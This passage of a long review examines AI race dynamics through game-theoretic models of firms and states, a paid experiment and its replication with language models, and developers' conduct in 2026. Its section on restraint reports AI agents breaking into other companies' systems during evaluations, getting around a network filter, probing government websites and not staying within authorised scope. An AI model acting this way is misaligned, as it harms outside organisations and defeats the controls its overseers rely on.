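| Competing firms, upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

If market share did not depend on capability at all, the firms would stop at 1.0 without any commitment. If it depended on capability twice as strongly, the upper limit would be 4.7. Doubling the hazard at every level would lower the limit from 3.5 to 1.7.

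All this assumes that stopping makes the firms safe. If the hazard λ stays at the level the frontier has reached, stopping only prevents it from rising further. A firm then compares its gain in profit with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with capability and r is the discount rate. In the example, that ratio never reaches 0.4, while firms that are level still gain 0.8, so the upper limit disappears. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level even prolongs the race, because firms have less future profit to protect. A persistent hazard may be closer to the case of AI, since a developer that stops training new models still has its old ones.

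### A stop that the rival doesn't see

The upper limit also depends on each firm knowing immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that this news arrives after a random delay. Until it arrives, the firm that has stopped falls behind its rival and still faces the hazard the rival creates.

In their example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b of 0.25. The hazard is constant at 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. If these are yearly rates, disaster strikes within a year with a probability of 63%. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2 years of it. Racing forever is an equilibrium if news arrives at a rate below

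ra / (λ − a + b) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 1/15 a year,

which means that the rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice. The delay can be this long because a small chance that the rival notices before disaster strikes is enough to make stopping worthwhile.

When news arrives faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, because the second to stop ends up slightly ahead, so they may hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that with fast enough detection, the frontier's expected overshoot of the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. With these numbers, slow detection alone is a fairly small obstacle to stopping.

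### A rival that might never stop

Distrust does more to prevent a slowdown. Each firm may think its rival could be a type that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy". A developer that sees no danger in its technology would also behave this way.

Two rational firms can stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows, or both can stop at the same known date. Stopping at the same date takes less trust if detection is slow. With the numbers above and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the chance that each firm gives its rival of being rational:

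| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster strikes |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or both race until disaster strikes |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever |

In the top range, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. It is at most 4.4% if each firm thinks the other has a 50% chance of being rational.

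These thresholds are low because the example assumes such a high hazard. A firm that thinks disaster is less likely must be more confident that its rival is rational before it will stop. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas imply that the firms race in every equilibrium unless each thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to be rational.

Faster detection can keep rivals from stopping. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, both can stop at a known date. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each is better off racing until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if detection takes less than about seven months on average. Improved monitoring that is still too slow could therefore undo an agreement that worked without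 it.

### Slowing down without stopping

A permanent stop is an extreme choice. If firms can resume, the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* no longer applies, and the threat of starting again can support either more racing or an earlier halt. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this case. In the model, safety advances at a constant speed g, and disaster is possible only when the frontier is ahead of safety.

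Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year (a = 0.2) and its rival's progress lowers it by 10% (b = 0.1). Both firms discount the future by 30% a year, safety moves at half of top speed, and the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the pace of safety, profits grow by 5% and there is no danger. Keeping pace with safety is therefore better for both if the hazard is above

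(1 − g)(a − b) = 5% a year.

Below 5%, lasting restraint is not an equilibrium because either firm can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

The calculation changes for a firm whose rival races regardless. By slowing to the pace of safety, it gives up half of its own growth, and the rival takes customers from it in any case. It also avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up and pushes the frontier forward again. Slowing down pays only if the hazard is above

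(1 − g)a = 10% a year.

Between 5% and 10%, racing and restraint are both equilibria. At 9%, for instance, restraint is worth 4.0 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 3.4. But neither firm gains by slowing down alone if the other always races. Above 10%, restraint is still an equilibrium, but constant racing is not.

Restraint also has to begin early, because firms that have already raced ahead of safety remain at risk while safety catches up. With a 9% hazard, two evenly matched firms that have raced ahead of safety for about 15 months do better to keep racing than to pause.

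When safety progress is faster, firms give up less by holding back, so both thresholds fall. The table shows this effect for a hazard of 3% a year.

| Speed of safety | Hazards at which both equilibria exist | Speed of the frontier at a 3% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% to 10% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2.5% to 5% | 0.75 or 1 |
| 0.9 | 1% to 2% | 0.9 |

Better safety research can slow the frontier by making it worthwhile for firms to hold back, although further safety gains then let it speed up again. Patient firms are also more inclined to slow down if the hazard grows as the frontier pulls ahead of safety, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows this way, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

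### Sprinting in secret

Between the two thresholds, firms can sustain restraint by threatening to race. Each keeps to the pace of safety as long as the other does, but races forever if it sees the other speed up. The threat is credible because a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too.

A deployment lag weakens this threat. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys its models, after a fixed delay. A firm that starts to race can then build a lead before its rival responds. If the lag is six months and the safe speed is half of top speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The lead is permanent because the rival can only match the firm's speed from then on.

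The second column of the table gives the lowest hazard at which restraint can last despite the lag. The third column shows how likely a firm must think its rival is to hold back before it would hold back too. It assumes a 9% hazard and a firm that must choose between racing from the start and keeping to the pace of safety until it sees its rival race.

| Deployment lag | Lowest hazard at which restraint can last | Chance of a restrained rival needed at a 9% hazard |
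|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | Any |
| 3 months | 5.3% | 14% |
| 6 months | 5.6% | 25% |
| 1 year | 6.1% | 42% |
| 2 years | 7.0% | 63% |

A lag of three to six months barely changes the lowest hazard at which restraint can last, but a firm then needs some confidence that its rival will also hold back. A firm that holds back while its rival sprints ends up permanently behind, so the longer the lag, the more it has to lose by trying restraint. Above a 10% hazard, restraint can last with any lag and without any threat.

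Detection matters for different reasons in the two papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm worries that its rival won't notice it has stopped, while the concern in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is that a rival could start without the firm noticing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay in detection. Their analysis probably understates the benefit, because it treats AI models as harmless until deployment, and a powerful internal model could already be dangerous.

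### What a state gains by waiting

Models of races between states reach very different conclusions about when rivals would slow down. In most of them, everyone suffers if AI goes wrong. The models differ more in whether one state slowing down makes disaster less likely, and in how much the winner gains.

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a state that holds back alone is no safer, so the outcome depends on how the danger compares with the winner's advantage.

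Their version with many rounds adds the profits that states make from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a danger cost of 1, both states earn 1 in each round without AGI if they pause and 0 if they race. If only one races, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Both pause until one accelerates, and then both race forever. By Abraham and colleagues' formula, the threat of a permanent race keeps both states pausing if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%. Above 50%, a state has too little future income at stake to deter it from accelerating. The threat also works only if each state can see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

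Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, looks at the last moment of a race, when each of two states can deploy AGI. The AGI is worth V and works safely with probability s. Deploying it costs I, and a failure costs each state D. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are

leader: sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: −(1 − s)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect its choice between them. A state prefers to lead whenever V is above I/s, but it expects a positive payoff from deployment only when V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect a net loss.

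With s = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper end to 112.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse disaster makes more deployments self-defeating but deters none. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first stays safe and a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys. If V is 40, leading is worth −18 and following −40, but both states get 0 if neither deploys. Each would therefore prefer to wait if it expected the other to wait too. This is the coordination game again, and Tan excludes its better outcome by treating the rival's acceleration as given. That may be reasonable in the final days of a race, but it is a poor basis for concluding that fear of disaster could never slow a race.

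Tan also considers a state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose the state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If a disaster means a loss of 200, leading reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × 200, or 20. This is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival go first. In this case, a greater fear of disaster makes the state hurry more.

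### When restraint makes a state safer

Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety matters. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Pausing eliminates the risk from a state's own victory but lowers its chance of winning if its rival races.

They measure the cost of losing control, C, against the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1. In one of their cases, losing the race safely is worth nothing and the stronger state usually wins. Their formulas give these outcomes for two level states, and for a pair in which the stronger state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice:

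| Cost of losing control | Level states | One state clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | The stronger pauses, the weaker races |
| 6 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

States that are level in the race could both pause when C is above 1.6, and they need no assurance about each other once it is above 8.9. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9 because losing matters less.

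Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the founding of AI safety institutes, and they think this brings a moratorium closer. Tan predicts that even a serious but survivable accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The two models' predictions differ mainly because waiting can prevent a disaster in only one of them. The polls and institutes are also rather indirect evidence, since a government can worry about AI and still put winning first.

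### Sharing technology with a laggard

A leader might also persuade its rival to give up part of the race. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain this.

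Paying a laggard to slow down would be a poor substitute for sharing technology with it. A laggard that received a single payment could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually get so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise.

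The result therefore depends on the laggard remaining a credible competitor. Stafford and Trager find that when the winner's advantage is large, a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. A laggard far behind cannot force the leader to share, and one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Good monitoring between the states helps, but it does not have to be perfect.

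Such a deal would not necessarily slow the frontier. The leader can continue its research, and the laggard no longer has to repeat it. The deal improves safety by reducing the number of competitors and the pressure to deploy untested technology. A forecaster assessing an agreement between two rivals would need to know whether it limits the leader's research or only the laggard's.

### From equilibrium to speed

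None of these models produces a date on its own. Fudenberg and Koh take the top speed as given, Abraham and colleagues take the chance of AGI in each round as given, and Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't include calendar time. In that last model, a state that pauses can still win the race, so "pause" describes the state's level of caution rather than a delay in months.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes a constant top speed, which rules out the acceleration seen in growth models where AI helps with research. A firm that sprints in secret therefore gains a lead that stays constant once its rival responds. If better AI speeds up research, the lead could keep growing, which would make a secret sprint more tempting and restraint harder to sustain.

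Even when the top speed of AI progress is known, there may be two possible outcomes, depending on whether developers race or slow down. Suppose the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year if developers race and half that if they go only as fast as safety work allows. Over three years, it would gain 45 points in the racing equilibrium and 22.5 in the slower one. A forecaster who thinks racing is 70% likely would expect an average gain of about 38 points, which neither equilibrium produces. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities is more informative than reporting the average.

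Those probabilities depend on what each developer expects the other to do as well as on the payoffs, because the same payoffs support both outcomes. With a 9% hazard and a six-month deployment lag, a developer should race if it thinks its rival has a 20% chance of holding back, but should hold back if it thinks the chance is 30%. The frontier would advance twice as fast if both developers believed the lower figure than if both believed the higher one.

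## Do people, language models and real developers race as the models predict?

The race models assume that developers know what they want and choose the best way to get it. To see how people behave in a race, researchers have used role-playing games and an experiment with fixed rules and real money. They have also run the same experiment with language models. The behavior of real developers is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret because nobody controls the conditions.

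### A role-playing game about AI

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams of people act as governments and technology companies racing towards advanced AI. There are typically four teams, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. In each turn, every team commits to its actions before seeing what the others have done. A team can take two policy actions it invents, such as negotiating an agreement or spying on a rival, and it divides its research effort among projects. It can keep its policy actions or its research secret.

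Research moves through four technology levels along two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for reinforcement learning. At the fourth level, a team can build radically transformative AI, the game's term for either an AGI that pursues goals or a broad collection of AI services.

Dice decide whether research succeeds in the game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which players roll one die for each unit of research talent they give a project. If a single six were enough for success, a project with three dice would succeed 42% of the time and one with six dice 67% of the time. As in the patent-race models, more effort makes success more likely in any given turn, but a smaller team can still get lucky and take the lead.

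*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In most games, the companies advanced faster than governments could plan for, and governments mainly reacted to problems after they appeared. Teams made international agreements, but these were often in danger of breaking down. Axios adds that the companies usually ended up racing each other, and that they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. The models by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Armstrong and colleagues do not include that option.

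The companies' behaviour in the game agrees with the race models but is weak evidence for them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most groups came to the game by word of mouth, often because they were already interested in AI risk, and people who expect a race may well act one out. A facilitator also has to judge on the spot what each policy action achieves and how safe an advanced AI turns out to be.

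Role-play may still be a good way to find moves that a model leaves out. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. A forecaster could reasonably use these games to add military action to a list of possible responses, but should not estimate its probability from how often players chose it.

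### Racing for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

Unsafe choices also earned more in the short run. Against a safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for an unsafe choice and 1 for a safe one. Against an unsafe rival, the figures were 2 and 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

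A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the players tied, each faced its own risk, and a player that lost faced none.

The rules give these expected payoffs, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round.

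| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, players who can only choose between these two plans are in a coordination game.

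But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which changes the incentives considerably. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice puts a player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Making that one choice is worth 103 points at a maximum risk of 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout, so even the highest risk level reduces the incentive to take a small lead only slightly.

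### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would choose safe development more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels. The temptation to take a small lead may partly explain this. Participants' general attitude to risk, which the experimenters measured beforehand by having them choose between gambles, did not predict their choices in the race either.

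The experimenters added the 10% level after seeing how people behaved at the other two. At that level, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for the players' backgrounds and for the influence two players in the same race have on each other.

Players' choices were more clearly associated with their rival's last move. In an exploratory regression on 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the association was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. They also warn that the association does not prove cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

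In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms hold back because each expects the other to speed up if it sprints. If people do answer unsafe choices with unsafe choices, that threat is believable. The same habit could also draw other players into a race that one player started by mistake.

The evidence seems weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. In the most detailed regression, being a full step ahead lowers the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only after a round where both players chose safely. After a round where the player was unsafe and the rival safe, being ahead slightly raises the odds. A simpler regression that ignores these combinations shows no clear tendency for players to make more unsafe choices when behind.

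Patent-race models predict that a follower eases off, so any tendency to speed up when behind would seem to contradict them. The experiment's rules could explain such a tendency. A follower in a patent race will probably never recover the money it spends on effort, but a player in the experiment with no hope of catching up earns more in each round by being unsafe and faces no setback, because setbacks only affect winners. The experiment is closer to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take few precautions because they have little to lose.

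One participant's setback could not harm the others, so the experiment does not test whether people hold back when a disaster would harm everyone. That is the central question in the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

The design comes from evolutionary race models by Han and co-authors, including *To regulate or not* (2020). In these models, players do not calculate an equilibrium. They occasionally compare themselves with someone else and may copy that person's strategy. In the version that Fernández Domingos and Han use, the chance that a player copies another is

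1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If β is 2, a player copies someone who earns one point more with a probability of 88%. If β is 0.01, the chance is only 62% even when the other person earns 50 points more. Players also switch to a random strategy now and then.

The model includes four strategies: one is always safe, one is always unsafe, and two copy the rival's previous move after opening either safe or unsafe. When the maximum risk is 10%, the always-unsafe strategy does best. At 60%, the copying strategy that opens unsafe does best, and at 90%, the one that opens safe does.

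With β at 2, the model predicts that 99% of choices will be unsafe at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle risk and 2% at the highest. People's choices were far less extreme. Fernández Domingos and Han got close to the human results by lowering β to 0.01 and making random switches more common. With that much noise, the model predicts fairly mixed behaviour under many payoffs, so the fit is not strong evidence that people learned this way.

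### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game, each against itself. It compared 60 records of play for each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

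GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, with 54%, but an average gives little information about how a player reached it. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records and found eleven patterns. People's records fell into all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two, each starting with a round in which both players were safe.

Claude Opus 5 was also much more sensitive to risk than people were. It almost always chose the unsafe option at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% as well. Under the payoff table, this is how two players who trust each other should play. That is easier to achieve when the rival is a copy of oneself, whereas human players had to guess what a stranger would do.

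It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Showing it the consequences of each choice for the current round raised its share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the game had not changed. The newer models may have understood the race better, but their choices alone cannot prove that they weighed the payoffs.

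Telling a language model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The language model results therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to behaviour.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Most race models predict that more rivals make a race faster, but the language models showed no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, and GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so this is a poor test of the prediction.

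### Why the games say nothing about the speed of AI

The speed of a simulated race depends on how many steps its designers assign to each choice. People made the unsafe choice 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. They advanced an average of 1.28 and 1.32 steps a round respectively, a difference of 3%. If the designers had made an unsafe choice worth 3 steps instead of 1.5, the same behaviour would have produced a difference of 8%. Forecasters therefore can't use either percentage to estimate how much time a real developer saves by doing less safety work.

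A round in the experiment doesn't represent a set number of months, and a step doesn't represent a known amount of capability. The dice and technology tree in Intelligence Rising reflect what its designers believed about AI research. Forecasters can use the games to refine their assumptions about how people respond to a rival, but they need other evidence to estimate how fast the technology will advance.

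The stakes were also small. The bonus for the whole experiment was at most £5, and participants represented only themselves. A company's management answers to investors, employees and governments, and it has far longer than the experiment's two minutes to decide.

### How often the lead changes

Fast progress by real developers has two broad explanations. They may push harder because of their rivals, as the race models predict, or each might push about as hard without rivals, because compute is getting cheaper and customers are willing to pay for better AI models.

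The capability scores already discussed show that the lead changed hands at least twice by the end of 2024. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. By December 2024 OpenAI was ahead again with o1, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's first period in the lead lasted at most 15 months, and Anthropic lost the lead within six months of June 2024. There may have been other changes between these dates. OpenAI also had the highest ECI score in September 2026, when Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 points.

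The lead can change within weeks. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes another combined score, and its *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September. By the end of the month, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 had scored five points higher than both.

The patent-race models associate close competition with high effort, but the lead would also change often if developers ignored each other completely. Suppose two developers both improve by 15 ECI points a year, each releases a model every four months, and their releases are two months apart. Every new model is then 2.5 points better than the rival's latest, so the lead changes every two months. Frequent lead changes are about equally likely whether or not developers respond to each other, so they should hardly affect a forecaster's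 view of whether they do.

The followers' lag is more informative. Epoch AI's comparisons put the best open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. In the simplest patent races, a follower that is clearly behind gives up, because only the winner gets anything. Open-weight developers have not given up. This favours the versions in which second place still earns something, and in those versions a rival increases each developer's effort by less.

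### Rising investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet raised their planned spending further in July. Much of this money is for AI data centres.

Either a race or rising demand would explain such growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The Business Times put it at over $40 billion in August 2026, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. A company with no rivals would also build data centres if its sales doubled or tripled each year. Cheaper compute could have a similar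 effect by making more uses of AI profitable.

The total also includes data centres that serve existing customers and outside companies renting computing power, which do not directly advance the frontier. It would be much better evidence of a race if developers had moved computing power from serving customers to research when a rival drew level, but they do not publish the figures needed to check this. The growth in spending therefore favours the race explanation only slightly, if at all.

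### Restraint in 2026

Developers had several reasons to slow down in 2026, so the year is a useful test of the race models. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

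Anthropic had also found that its models broke into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, the day before it released Claude Fable 5.1, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also paused training of its top AI models in late September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent that had got around a network filter during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026)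 that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the strictest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer never gains by holding back alone, but not against race models in general. Most race models allow a developer to be careful about a danger that falls partly on itself, as it did here and in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. A developer whose agents attack other companies can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it would want to fix the problem even if it had no competitors.

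Anthropic's conditions for a pause are stronger evidence that rivals matter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that ignored its rivals would have no reason to include such a condition. If a forecaster starts at even odds that rivalry affects Anthropic's pace, and thinks this statement is five times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, the odds become 5:1, or 83%. The factor of five is a guess, kept modest because a company might blame competition for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

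### Calls to go slower together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

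This is how developers would behave in a coordination game. They begin with a step that slows them only slightly and makes it easier to see what the others are doing. Developers are less likely to call for a common limit if they ignore each other, although a company might also do so to please regulators or hold back a competitor.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less enthusiastic. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen itself. A company without the leading model can gain by continuing while the leaders slow down, as the weaker state does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Zuckerberg may also simply believe that each company can manage its own risks, and one statement is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

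On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force and sets no limit on research, so signing it is little evidence of whether a developer will race.

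OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models throughout this period. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, shortly before OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Models take months to prepare, so these releases mostly reflect decisions made before the pauses and don't prove that rivals took advantage of OpenAI's caution. Any change in the rivals' research effort would become visible only after the usual deployment lag.

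The November assessments by METR and by Lifland and colleagues show progress speeding up, but most of the months they cover came before the pauses. Two weeks of lost progress would also be hard to see, because at 15 ECI points a year they amount to about 0.6 points.

### A frontier without rivals

To measure how much rivalry speeds up AI, a researcher would need to compare two frontiers with the same technology, only one of which has competing developers. But there is only one frontier, and several developers have competed there throughout the period the ECI covers. They buy chips from the same suppliers, hire from the same group of researchers and read the same papers. If one developer stopped competing, the others would still benefit from an industry that competition had helped to build.

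The period after GPT-4 is the nearest thing to a comparison. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rose about four times as fast in the 14 months after June 2024, when the lead had begun to pass between developers, as in the 15 months before. A race model would predict this if competition had become closer. But reasoning models arrived in the second period and would explain much of the speedup on their own. OpenAI also had strong rivals in the first period, even if their models scored lower.

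A long pause by one leading developer would make a better test. In Gan's model, the other developers respond by doing somewhat less research. If developers do not react to each other, the others' research shares should stay the same. Outsiders could tell the difference only if the remaining developers reported how they divided their compute before and after the pause. They would also have to rule out other causes, since an accident serious enough to stop one developer would probably make the others more careful too.

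In their laboratory experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but gave every participant a rival, so nobody knows how often the same people would have chosen unsafe development without one. A version without rivals would be easy to run, for example by giving the prize to anyone who gets past a fixed number of steps. It would show whether competition makes people less careful in this game, but not how competition affects the speed of AI progress.

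## How can beliefs about the technology and about rivals be joined in one forecast?

Growth models show how arrival dates depend on effort, and race models suggest why developers would choose a particular level of effort. A forecaster can combine them by adding developers' behaviour to simulations like the AI Futures Project's. In each run, the forecaster draws the technology's parameters at random, works out how hard developers would push given those parameters, and calculates an arrival date from both. When new evidence comes in, the forecaster gives more weight to the runs that fit it.

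Published models usually cover only part of this procedure. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that are unsure how many breakthroughs transformative AI needs and how likely a breakthrough is in any given month. They update their beliefs every year by Bayes' rule. The model takes the pace of AI development as given, although the paper says this pace probably depends on private investment and government policy. The AI Futures Model samples many more parameters, but the forecaster fixes the growth of compute and staff beforehand. Gan solves for the developers' behaviour, but for only one set of parameters at a time.

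### Solving for behaviour or guessing it

The forecaster can find the developers' effort in each run by solving for an equilibrium, as Gan does. The alternative is adversarial risk analysis, which *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes as putting subjective probabilities on an opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) explains the difference with two players, Brenda and Charles. Both make decisions in a game, but in her own analysis Brenda treats Charles's choice as a chance event and assigns probabilities to it. A forecaster outside the race would treat every developer's choice as a chance event.

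This method can handle developers who make mistakes or expect different equilibria, but the probabilities may be little more than guesses. If the forecaster draws each developer's effort separately, many runs will also contain combinations that would not last, such as one developer holding back for years while its rival openly sprints ahead. Requiring an equilibrium rules those out, but a simulation may not always find one. When Gan halved the safety knowledge that a month of safety research produces, a numerical search found no equilibrium in which all developers chose the same research share.

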